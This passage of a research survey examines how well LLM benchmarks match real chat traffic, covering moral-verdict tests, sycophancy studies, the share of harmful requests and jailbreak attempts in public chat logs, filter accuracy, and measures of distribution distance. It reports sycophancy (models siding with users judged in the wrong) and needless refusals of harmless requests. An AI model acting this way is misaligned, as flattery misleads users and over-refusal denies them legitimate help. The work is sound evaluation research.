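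The average also hides large changes in both directions. The rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.17, so for these eight models the one-word verdicts did not help predict which model would be more lenient in a free reply.

Changing the narrator also affects verdicts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold posts in the third person, as most vignettes do, 27.3% of verdicts changed, compared with 7.5% after trivial edits such as a change in the weather. A researcher who rewrites a user's message as a third-person vignette may therefore change the verdict even if every relevant fact stays the same.

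### Siding with the person who asks

Many people worry more about whether a model tells users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy, than about which moral theory it follows. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from the AITA forum and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions. The models affirmed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. They affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of the AITA posts, all of which the forum had judged against the writer.

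For the general requests, these rates exclude replies that neither affirmed nor criticised what the user had done. The median model affirmed or criticised the user's actions in only 885 replies, so about 70% of its advice contained no explicit judgment. A test that requires a verdict on every case misses replies without a judgment, which were the most common kind.

In one of the study's experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either tended to affirm them or didn't. The affirming model left people about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

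Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports how often Claude was sycophantic in real conversations. From a million Claude conversations in March and April 2026, Anthropic kept one per user and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used another model to classify whether Claude was sycophantic, for example by agreeing that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side. The model classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Since relationships made up 12% of the conversations, they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

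The 51% and 25% figures would be compatible even if the models and scoring were the same, because the AITA figure covers only people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. If a model sided with half of such people, and a fifth of those asking about relationships were in the wrong, it would side with someone in the wrong in 10% of relationship conversations. Nobody knows what fraction of these users are actually in the wrong, because the conversations don't include the other person's account.

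Real conversations also continue after the first answer, so a test with a single vignette and a single answer can't capture the pressure of users pushing back. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations in which users pushed back, twice the rate in the others. Users pushed back most often about relationships, in 21% of conversations on that topic.

Anthropic used these patterns to write training examples for later models. In a test on real conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy about relationships as Opus 4.6. Anthropic had picked conversations in which earlier models had sided with the user, so the improvement in ordinary conversations could be larger or smaller. Anthropic also can't separate the effect of the new examples from that of other changes in training.

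Asking a model for agreement can have the opposite effect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ended posts with a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here", verdicts against the writer rose by 1.9 points. One post came from a man who had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Adding only that line changed the verdicts of three of the four models from blaming nobody to blaming him.

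A model's answers can also depend on whether it is used through its API or its chat product. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave the same AITA posts to four recent models in both ways. Pooled over four measures, sycophancy was more common in the chat products of ChatGPT (81.6%, against 63.6% through the API), Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek showed the reverse, most clearly when it judged the same conflict from both sides. It told both parties they were not at fault in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43.0% in the chat product. This is harder to defend than softened criticism, which the pooled measures include and which is sometimes just polite.

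### Questionnaires, opinions and real requests

Researchers have also tried to measure models' values with questionnaires designed for people. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that 10 of 12 earlier studies used prompts meant to force models to pick an answer. Without such prompts, even the most compliant of the ten models they tested gave no valid answer about a quarter of the time.

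They then asked two of the models to write their opinions in a more natural form, such as a blog post, while still taking a clear side. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement. Both models are now very old, but the result shows that a model's questionnaire answers can be the opposite of the opinions it expresses in more natural writing.

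Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight newer open models on both questionnaires and real requests. The 104 requests came from chat logs, Reddit and an advice column. Each came with five prepared replies linked to particular values or personality traits, and the researchers measured how likely each model was to produce each reply. A model's values ranked similarly on two questionnaires about values (average correlation 0.74), but the correlation between either questionnaire and the replies was only about 0.3.

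One reason is that questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure, so a model can give consistent and socially desirable answers. When Song and colleagues disguised the items, the answers became less consistent. The prepared replies are also not the model's own advice. When the researchers mixed the five prepared replies with ten the model had written and ranked all 15 by how likely the model was to produce them, the highest-ranked prepared reply typically came fourth. For people, the questionnaires helped predict which replies they identified with. A questionnaire that works for people therefore needs to be validated on models before anyone uses it on them.

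*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) instead built its test from writing requests in five collections of real user conversations. It replaced the topic of each request with a blank and kept misspellings such as "poeem". It then combined 3,916 of these templates with 212 political issues, each worded in a neutral, positive and negative way, to make about 2.49 million prompts. With neutral wording, each of the eight models took the same stance in at least half of its replies on 70% or more of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, including 69 on which its usual stance was neutral or mixed.

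This is strong evidence of default opinions in writing tasks because the result doesn't depend on one phrasing. But the mix of prompts is artificial. Each template appears equally often with each issue, so a rap about cryptocurrency regulation counts as much as an essay about it.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) sorts the values that a model expressed in real conversations into a hierarchy. This method avoids test prompts, but its results depend on what users ask for. A model used mostly to edit reports will have more occasion to express professionalism than mercy, regardless of how it would answer a moral test case such as the trolley problem.

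### What a verdict can and can't show

Vignettes are useful because they isolate one consideration, as they do in research on human moral judgment. When Himmelreich described the trolley and footbridge dilemmas in full, GPT-4o always approved of pulling the lever and never of pushing the person. The death toll is the same in both dilemmas, so something else affected its answers.

It doesn't show why the model answered differently. Even in people, willingness to sacrifice one person for five can go with selfish or antisocial attitudes, as Himmelreich notes, so it isn't clear evidence of concern for the greater good. Researchers can also isolate a consideration without trolley problems, as with the edited forum posts, which kept a real dispute and changed only the narrator, a detail or a single sentence.

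Advice can differ from a verdict without being inconsistent with it, because judging someone and helping them are different acts. A friend who thinks you behaved badly may still help you write the apology without first saying you were at fault. Withholding blame can also be more honest when only one side has spoken. So some of the 21% of free replies that gave no verdict may have been better than the forced answers.

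This defence has limits. Ana's model could say that the wife should know and then suggest that the brother tell her first without contradicting itself. But if it said that she should know and then encouraged the writer to keep the secret until after Thursday, its advice would conflict with its verdict. To find such conflicts, researchers would need to check whether following the advice leads to the outcome the model endorsed. They can't tell this from how often each answer assigns blame.

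## How common are harmful requests, and do safety test sets resemble them?

In most public collections of real chats, filters or human readers flag about 3% to 7% of user messages as harmful, mostly for sexual content. The share is probably lower in consumer products, but the best public figures for ChatGPT measure harmful replies, not harmful requests. Safety test sets don't closely resemble either kind of traffic, because their prompts are shorter and blunter and cover the kinds of harm far more evenly.

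### Estimates by source and year

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled first messages sent to the Vicuna demo during two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages that an automatic filter hadn't already cleared as harmless. Of 10,166 messages, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were attempts to jailbreak the model, or trick it into breaking its rules.

Later collections are too large to label by hand, so researchers usually run them through OpenAI's moderation filter, which flags sexual content, harassment, hate, violence and self-harm.

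| Source | Period | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | March to April 2023 | First messages labelled toxic | 7.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | User turns the filter flagged | 3.1% |
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | User turns the filter flagged | 6.1% |
| SHARECHAT | April 2023 to October 2025 | User turns the filter flagged | 2.9% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | Replies with disallowed content | at most 0.27% |

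A flagged message isn't necessarily a harmful request. An explicit story about two adults can set off the filter, while a polite request for a phishing email may not. Filters also disagree. *WildChat* reports that a second filter, Detoxify, flagged 8.1% of user turns. At least one filter flagged 10.5%, but both flagged only 3.7%. When the researchers checked turns that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic.

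These figures don't show a trend over time. Yan and colleagues point out that SHARECHAT has less toxicity than WildChat, but SHARECHAT contains only conversations that people chose to make public. ShareGPT, an older collection of shared conversations, has a rate of 0.16%, so comparing SHARECHAT with ShareGPT would suggest a large rise.

The ChatGPT figure is the sum of nine categories that Williams and colleagues measured separately. One reply can belong to several categories, so the sum is an upper limit on replies in those nine. Requests for such content are probably much more common than the replies, since the model refuses many of them. The total also doesn't show how individual categories changed. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, replies that helped with violent or non-violent wrongdoing fell from 66 to 27 per 100,000, while disallowed sexual content rose from 69 to 110.

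### Why research chatbots attract more of these requests

The WildChat paper suggests that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site that required an account. Links to the chatbot also circulated on Reddit forums, which may have brought in particular groups of users. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) warns against applying results from WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M to consumer products, because both attracted many enthusiasts and testers.

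A few people can have a large effect on such a dataset. Seven well-known jailbreaking texts appear 9,845 times in WildChat, but at most 1,297 users sent them, about 0.6% of all users. A third of the larger WildChat release is classed as toxic, but that is a share of whole conversations, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.1%, which is a share of turns.

Some users also persist after a refusal. In one group of WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Kireyev found that 78% of the non-empty messages following a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request.

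Outsiders have trouble checking how different consumer products are. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that companies may count erotic conversations under broad headings such as content creation. Public datasets often leave out harmful material, and they lag live traffic by six to 12 months, according to the description of *sharetrawl*, a newer collection of shared conversations that keeps toxic replies.

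### What safety test sets contain

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a typical set of harmful requests. The set draws on four standard collections, excludes requests of more than 64 tokens and has 25 requests for each of ten categories of harm. Two categories were so rare in those collections that they had to be filled from a fifth. The 250 requests average 16 tokens, compared with 296 for a WildChat message.

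Real harmful requests are spread much less evenly across categories. Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of the user turns that OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat, so a set of 250 requests with the same mix would contain about 221 sexual ones. Malicious cybersecurity prompts are also uneven. *PurpCode* (2025) sorts them into ten categories and finds that those from real conversations are heavily concentrated in intrusion techniques, while those written by experts or language models are balanced.

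Test prompts also tend to state the harm outright. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that two standard sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain unusually many phrases such as "commit identity theft". It argues that even minimally skilled criminals rarely write like this. That may be true of careful criminals, but some real users are just as blunt. *PurpCode* describes real malicious prompts as plain and goal-driven, and one WildChat user asked for help making a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes".

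Real attempts to get round the rules are also hard to recognise by their complexity. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compares them with normal chats in a collection of 2.2 million conversations and finds that the two overlap substantially in complexity. But it identifies these attempts by a toxicity score, so it probably includes many conversations in which people were simply rude or explicit.

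Tests for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, are also unrepresentative, because they consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous. An example from *aiXamine* (2025) is "how to kill a Python process", which asks how to stop a program. A model that refuses 10% of these prompts may refuse a far smaller share of ordinary requests, because few of those look dangerous.

### How filters did on real messages

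In 2023, most toxicity filters had learned from social media posts and similar text, where people insult each other directly. Chatbot users more often ask questions or give instructions. Lin and colleagues tested four existing filters on ToxicChat, and then trained one small model on different collections to see how much the training text mattered:

| Filter | Toxic messages caught | Flags that were correct | Jailbreaking attempts caught |
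|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 11.7% | 84.3% | 10.5% |
| Perspective API | 2.7% | 90.9% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% | 8.1% |
| Small model trained on six other collections | 37.2% | 50.2% | 5.1% |
| The same model trained on ToxicChat | 68.7% | 75.9% | 83.5% |

The first two were usually right when they flagged a message, but they missed nearly all the harmful ones. HateBERT caught more, but its flags were no more accurate than random flags.

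Training on real chats helped greatly, though the benefit was probably smaller than the test showed. Lin and colleagues split the messages at random, so the training and test halves came from the same two weeks on the same site. People copy jailbreaking texts from each other, so the model may have caught some because it had seen near-copies in training.

Researchers still use ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives OpenAI's filter a score of 61.4 on it, but only 37.8 on AEGIS2.0 and 12.1 on WildGuardMix, two curated safety sets. A poor result on a curated set therefore doesn't always mean a poor result on real messages. SHARECHAT is the nearest recent counterpart to ToxicChat, but its messages were run through filters and not all labelled by hand, so it can't show how many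 harmful ones the filters missed.

People also disagree about what a filter should catch. *CourtGuard* (2026) reports that, in an audit of ToxicChat's labels, many disagreements arose because one label was based on the user's intent and the other on the chatbot's reply. For example, if a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the request was still harmful but the conversation did no damage.

### Ordinary questions about security

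Questions about computer security are a good test of this problem, because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, started with the 3.2 million conversations in the larger WildChat release that excludes toxic ones. They kept the English prompts and removed duplicates and very long texts, which left 1.7 million. Three language models then picked out 14,727 prompts about digital security or privacy, or slightly under 1%. One prompt can belong to several topics:

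| Topic | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Network and system security | 4,847 |
| Application and data security | 4,552 |
| System compromise and exploitation | 3,147 |
| Accounts and passwords | 2,442 |
| Data privacy and ethics | 2,239 |
| Social engineering, such as scams | 1,960 |
| Emerging technologies | 1,132 |
| Platform rules and enforcement | 377 |
| Online harassment and safety | 336 |

Two researchers read 50 prompts on each of nine security topics. A third of the 450 prompts asked for general knowledge, 11.8% were about protection against a threat, and 6.9% asked for something harmful or offensive. Because the topics differ in size but were sampled equally, each harassment prompt represents about seven prompts and each network prompt about 97, so the 6.9% isn't the share among all security prompts. The sample also excludes every conversation already marked as toxic.

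Many of the harmless requests look suspicious out of context. One user wanted to waste a scammer's time with a reply that would fool the scammer into thinking they had found a victim. A filter for deception could easily block this request. Conversely, a request for a list of browser weaknesses can look professional whether the writer plans to fix them or exploit them.

Some requests call for a partial refusal. One person asked how to hide a small computer holding passwords and cryptocurrency in case the police raided their home, and which kind of storage would last longest. Kim and colleagues' checklist for a good answer includes declining to help with the hiding but giving sound advice on storage and encryption. A test that records only "refused" or "answered" can't properly score this kind of reply.

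Kim and colleagues gave five models 270 requests for advice, ten times each. On average across the ten runs, GPT-5.5 gave good answers to 98% of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro to 94%, Claude Opus 4.7 to 91%, Qwen 3 to 77% and Llama 4 Scout to 47%. Most of the worst answers contained factual errors. For instance, Llama 4 Scout mistook "dox" (to publish someone's private details) for the antibiotic doxycycline.

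Other low-scoring answers helped with requests the model should have refused, but the three models acting as judges often disagreed about these. For requests to get round a platform's restrictions, Llama 4 was judged to have wrongly helped in one, three or five of ten runs, depending on the judge. Needless refusal wasn't among the main faults, which suggests that these models can answer most everyday security questions without refusing too often.

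### Two kinds of error

A filter can miss a harmful request or stop a harmless one. As with alarms for suicidal messages, most of the requests it stops may be harmless if harmful ones are rare. Write p for the share of requests that are harmful, r for the share of those that the filter catches, and a for the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The number of harmless requests stopped for each harmful one is

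(1 − p) × a / (p × r)

Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about ten harmless requests for each harmful one.

The same filter looks much better on a typical test set. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

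| Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests stopped per 100,000 | Harmless requests stopped per 100,000 | Stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (as in XSTest) | 42,222 | 556 | 98.7% |
| 7.1% (as in ToxicChat) | 6,745 | 929 | 87.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1 in 1,000 harmless requests for most of the requests it blocks to be harmful. Anthropic has achieved a rate that low with a filter for a narrower set of dangers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this filter refused 0.05% of real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, including any it was right to refuse.

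A filter can wrongly refuse few questions overall but many from specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of basic chemistry questions but 26% of expert ones. If expert chemistry made up 1 in 1,000 queries, those errors would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, even though the filter would block about a quarter of expert chemistry questions. Larger filters generally made fewer such mistakes.

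### Refusals of harmless requests

Kireyev's study offers some of the best evidence on how often models refuse real prompts. It covers 15 models, all now old, in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and concentrates on messages that OpenAI's filter gave at least a slightly raised risk score. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of these and Vicuna-13b about 24%.

Kireyev didn't label which refusals were needless, but some clearly were. One user asked Vicuna for the kind of speech gangsters give their younger brothers, and wanted it "a little more violent". The model refused in one conversation and answered the identical request in another, so a test that runs each prompt only once may miss a refusal that many users would get.

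Kireyev could estimate how refusals affected users because the same model sometimes refused a prompt and sometimes answered it. In seven of 13 combinations of model and user group, a refusal lowered the chance that people would send another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. A simple comparison can exaggerate the effect, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner anyway. After Kireyev accounted for this, the gap for the model Koala shrank from 21 points to a statistically uncertain 3.

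Newer models can still refuse too much in specialised work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), models screened biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37 of 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The researchers constructed these items, so the rates don't show how often models refuse biologists in practice.

### Whether tests should match real frequencies

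Estimating how many harmful replies and needless refusals to expect requires a sample that resembles real traffic, as with any other failure. Such a sample also includes ordinary requests that no tester would think of. OpenAI's difficult prompts were worse than a plain sample at predicting whether failures would become more or less common.

But past frequencies don't reliably predict what an attacker will do, because the attacker chooses the input. A random sample will probably miss a rare wording that gets dangerous help, while a determined person may keep trying until they find it. Others can then copy it, as hundreds of WildChat users did with a single text. A test with WildChat's mix would also contain mostly sexual content and few of the most dangerous requests.

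Spreading prompts evenly over categories only partly solves this. If a model passes all 25 prompts in a category, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 11% (at 95% confidence). A set of 25 blunt requests also doesn't show how the model would respond to someone who changes their approach after each refusal.

Testers can estimate how often a filter blocks harmless requests by running it on a large sample of ordinary traffic, plus extra prompts from chemists, security workers and others whose questions look dangerous. They need skilled people who try to defeat the filter to find out which harmful requests it misses.

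## How can the distance between two sets of prompts be measured?

The simplest way is to sort both sets into the same categories and compare the shares. Suppose that 50% of a product's traffic asks for advice, 30% for writing and 20% for code, while a benchmark has 10% advice, 10% writing and 80% code. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

½ × (|0.5 − 0.1| + |0.3 − 0.1| + |0.2 − 0.8|) = ½ × 1.2 = 0.6

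The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. Here, the distance means that matching the traffic would require replacing 60% of the benchmark's items.

The distance also limits how well anyone can guess a prompt's source from its category. If a prompt is equally likely to come from either set, the best possible accuracy is (1 + distance) / 2. Here, the best strategy is to guess "benchmark" for code and "real" for everything else, which is right for 80% of the prompts from each set.

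The distance depends on how the categories are chosen. Merging writing and code into one category would lower it to 0.4, and splitting categories further could raise it above 0.6. The measure also ignores differences within a category, so the exam question about ibuprofen and the message about the father's tablets could both count as health.

### Measures that need no categories

Researchers can compare prompts without categories by using an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, measures the distance between two user inputs as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so identical texts have a distance of 0.

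With vectors, researchers can count how many real prompts come close to any benchmark item. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) does this for a million queries that AI agents sent to a search service between June and December 2025. Fewer than 0.4% had a similarity above 0.7 to any question in four popular benchmarks, including GAIA and FRAMES. The figure is low partly because a small benchmark can't come close to many queries, even if its questions are typical. Similarities from different embedding models aren't on the same scale, so this 0.7 threshold may be stricter or looser than the 0.7 Arena used to find duplicates.

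*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes how to compare two whole sets with a classifier. For prompts, a researcher takes equal numbers from each set, labels each prompt with its source, shuffles them and holds some out. The researcher then trains a classifier on the rest to predict the source, and measures its accuracy on the held-out prompts. If the sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%. With 1,000 held-out prompts, accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. With 100,000, the threshold is about 50.3%, so a very large test can detect a difference too small to matter.

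The total variation distance between the two sets is at least 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is the share of prompts that a classifier assigns to the correct set. For example, an accuracy of 90% implies a distance of at least 0.8, apart from sampling error. The distance could be larger because a better classifier might separate the sets more completely.

If one set is much larger than the other, accuracy can mislead, because a classifier that always guesses the larger set will usually be right. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen benchmark item a higher "benchmark" score than a randomly chosen real prompt, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

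A classifier can reach high accuracy by using a trivial clue, such as the "(A)" before a multiple-choice answer. Researchers can check for this by reading the prompts it classified most confidently, removing the clue and retraining the classifier. Near-duplicates are another problem, because the classifier can recognise a template that appears in both the training and test sets instead of learning a general difference. Some prompts must also be held out for testing, so *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers these tests unsuitable for small datasets. Win-rate studies are similar, but use a judge instead of a trained classifier.

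Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) requires no training. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between the two sets' averages that any function in a chosen family can produce. In practice, researchers choose a kernel, a formula for how alike two texts are, and calculate

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

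In the running example, suppose the similarity is 1 for two prompts in the same category and 0 otherwise. Two random real prompts match 38% of the time, two benchmark items 66%, and a real prompt and a benchmark item 24%. MMD² is therefore 0.38 + 0.66 − 2 × 0.24 = 0.56. If the similarity between advice and writing were 0.5 instead of 0, MMD² would be 0.64, even with the same prompts.

With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But when researchers apply it to embeddings, it can't detect differences that the embeddings don't capture. Lopez-Paz and Oquab object that its units are hard to interpret. The simplest estimate is biased upwards, partly because it counts each text's similarity to itself. Gretton and colleagues give a corrected version that leaves out these self-comparisons and can be slightly negative.

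MAUVE was designed to compare machine-written text with human text, but it works on any two collections. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, recommend starting by grouping the vectors from both sets into clusters. The shares of each set in the clusters form two distributions, P and Q. Then mix the two in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measure how far P and Q each are from the mixture using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

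KL(P‖R) = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

MAUVE is the area under the curve traced by the points (e^−KL(P‖R), e^−KL(Q‖R)) as λ goes from 0 to 1. Unlike the other measures here, a higher score means the sets are more alike. In this basic form, two sets with nothing in common would score 0.5. The usual software multiplies both divergences by 5 first, which spreads the scores over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

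If each category counts as one cluster, the running example gives these results:

| Measure | Identical sets | Nothing in common | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Best possible accuracy | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Best possible AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| MMD², same-category kernel | 0 | varies, at most 2 | 0.56 |
| MAUVE, basic formula | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| MAUVE, divergences multiplied by 5 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.35 |

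A MAUVE score of 0.92 looks like a close match and 0.35 looks like a poor one, but both describe the same two sets.

### Why a score needs a baseline

Sample size also affects the score. For a close relative of MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues show that the error grows at most roughly in line with

√(k / n) + k / n + 1 / k

where n is the number of texts in each set and k the number of clusters. More clusters capture finer differences but leave fewer texts in each, so their shares become less certain.

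The choice of embedding model can matter too. When Pillutla and colleagues ranked text generators by MAUVE, embeddings from two different language models gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. An older method that averages the vectors of individual words agreed even better with the default (0.99), but it ignores word order, so it would give scrambled sentences the same score. A method based only on shared three-token sequences agreed less well (0.73). These correlations measure agreement between rankings, and the scores themselves can change even if the order doesn't. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) includes a similar check on its rankings of user simulators, with three embedding models and three clustering methods.

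The best way to interpret a score is to compare it with the distance between two random halves of one set. In the running example, two random samples of 100 real prompts would differ by about 0.08 in total variation distance on average, just by chance. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, the average would be about 0.02. A benchmark of 100 items that was 0.08 away from 100 real prompts could therefore be as close to the traffic as another sample of the traffic. The halves should be as large as the sets in the main comparison, and both distances should be measured with the same settings.

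### WildChat compared with itself

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used a baseline of this kind. Their framework, LENS, measures how far real prompts differ from one another and whether the difference affects models. They took about 479,000 English opening prompts from WildChat and made 192 pairings:

- 64 compared earlier prompts with later ones, after the researchers had divided the collection into 12 equal periods.
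- 56 compared groups of users, based on when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent a day.
- 72 compared places, such as California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers then fine-tuned three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and replies from WildChat. They used 27 training sets, which produced 81 models. For each pairing, two models answered the same 100 prompts from one group. One model had been trained on the other group, and the second on data that matched the test prompts. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

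| Comparison | Average MAUVE | Lost to the matching model | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs of samples | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| User groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Most of the remaining comparisons were ties. Random samples scored 0.96, so chance can't explain the much lower scores for the other comparisons.

The "73% average loss" in the paper's summary means that models lost 73% of comparisons against a model trained on matching data, not that their scores fell by 73%. If there were no ties, two equally good models would each lose half the time, and a model whose answers were always slightly worse could lose every time. In the time comparisons, the models lost 44 of every 100 and won 37, a fairly small disadvantage.

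The results for places and user groups are much more lopsided. Better training data in some groups can't explain this, because the researchers tested each pair of groups in both directions. A model trained on better data would do better on both its own group's prompts and the other group's, so the effect would roughly cancel out.

Near-duplicates might explain part of the advantage. The researchers removed exact duplicates and kept the test prompts out of the matching training data, but people who send many prompts often reuse a template. When Seegmiller and Preum read a sample, they found variations of one template several times. A matching model may therefore have trained on a prompt very similar to the test prompt and a good answer to it from one of OpenAI's models.

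A few prolific users could also make places look more different than they are. The researchers published two prompts from Pennsylvania as typical, and both ask for scripts about college sport. One of the Paris examples is in French, so the filter for English prompts evidently let through some in other languages. The MAUVE score of 0.05 may therefore reflect who happened to use the site in each place more than cultural differences.

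The 81 models were small, and each learned from at most 10,000 prompts from a particular period, group or place. The results are relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' messages, but they don't show that a large general-purpose model would lose as much when its users change.

### Reweighting a benchmark

If the categories and true shares are known, a tester can correct for the wrong mix by giving each benchmark item a weight equal to its category's share of real traffic divided by its share of the benchmark. Suppose the running example has 1,000 items and the model passes 60% of the advice items, 70% of the writing items and 90% of the code items:

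| Category | Benchmark items | Weight | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 100 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 60% |
| Writing | 100 | 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 | 70% |
| Code | 800 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 90% |

The raw pass rate is 85%, but the reweighted one is 69% (0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 90).

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it now depends mostly on the 200 advice and writing items. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision:

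(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 100 × 3² + 800 × 0.25²) = 1,000,000 / 3,450 ≈ 290

So the 1,000 items give only about as much precision as 290 would, which nearly doubles the margin of error. For a pass rate of 69%, it grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5. Adding 100 advice items would reduce it far more than adding 100 code items.

If there are no categories, a classifier can supply the weights. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) explains that a classifier's odds give the ratio between the two distributions, up to a known constant. If the sets are equally large and the classifier gives a benchmark item an 80% chance of being real, the item's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. This works poorly when the sets are very different, because nearly every benchmark item can get a weight near zero, and the result then depends on the few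 items the classifier couldn't clearly identify as artificial.

Reweighting can't make up for a type of prompt that the benchmark lacks. If there were no advice items, the weight for advice would be 0.5 / 0, and extra weight on writing and code wouldn't show how the model handles advice. The tester would know only that the overall pass rate lies between 39%, if the model fails every advice request, and 89%, if it passes every one. Reweighting also doesn't help if every advice item is a tidy exam question, because it changes only the share of each type of prompt.

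### Matching benchmark items to real queries

*MixEval* (Ni, Xue et al., 2024) compared benchmarks with chat logs and with about two million queries that a model had found on web pages. Up to 1,000 queries from each source were turned into vectors and placed on a two-dimensional map that mostly reflects topic. The chat logs, which included WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, were generally closer to the web queries than the benchmarks were, and ShareGPT was the closest. Most benchmarks covered a narrower or more technical range of topics. BoolQ and Natural Questions, which both use questions from Google Search, matched real queries better than most benchmarks, as did MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

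The researchers then used the web queries to build a new benchmark. For each query, they picked the item with the most similar vector from a pool of 18 existing benchmarks, subject to a limit on the length of any accompanying text. The items keep their fixed answers, so they are easy to mark, and their mix of topics is closer to that of the web. About 31% of the 4,000 items came from the trivia test TriviaQA and 21% from MMLU. The new benchmark's ranking of models had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's votes, and a harder subset reached 0.96. The models date from 2023 and 2024. They vary widely in ability, which makes high correlations easier to reach, as in the comparison of translated and native tests.

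This is a kind of reweighting, and it has the same limit. Every query is matched with its nearest item, even if nothing in the pool is close. A request to soften a cover letter might be matched with a trivia question about letters. The questions in MixEval average only 23 tokens, so matching the topics doesn't reproduce the long texts that users paste in. Ni and colleagues chose web queries because these come from a larger population than any chat log does, but people may write differently on a web page than to a chatbot.

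### When distance in text matters for behaviour

A large distance between two sets affects a model's average score only if the model does better on some kinds of prompt than on others. With labelled categories, and the same pass rate for each category in both sets, the overall scores can differ by at most

total variation distance × (highest pass rate − lowest pass rate)

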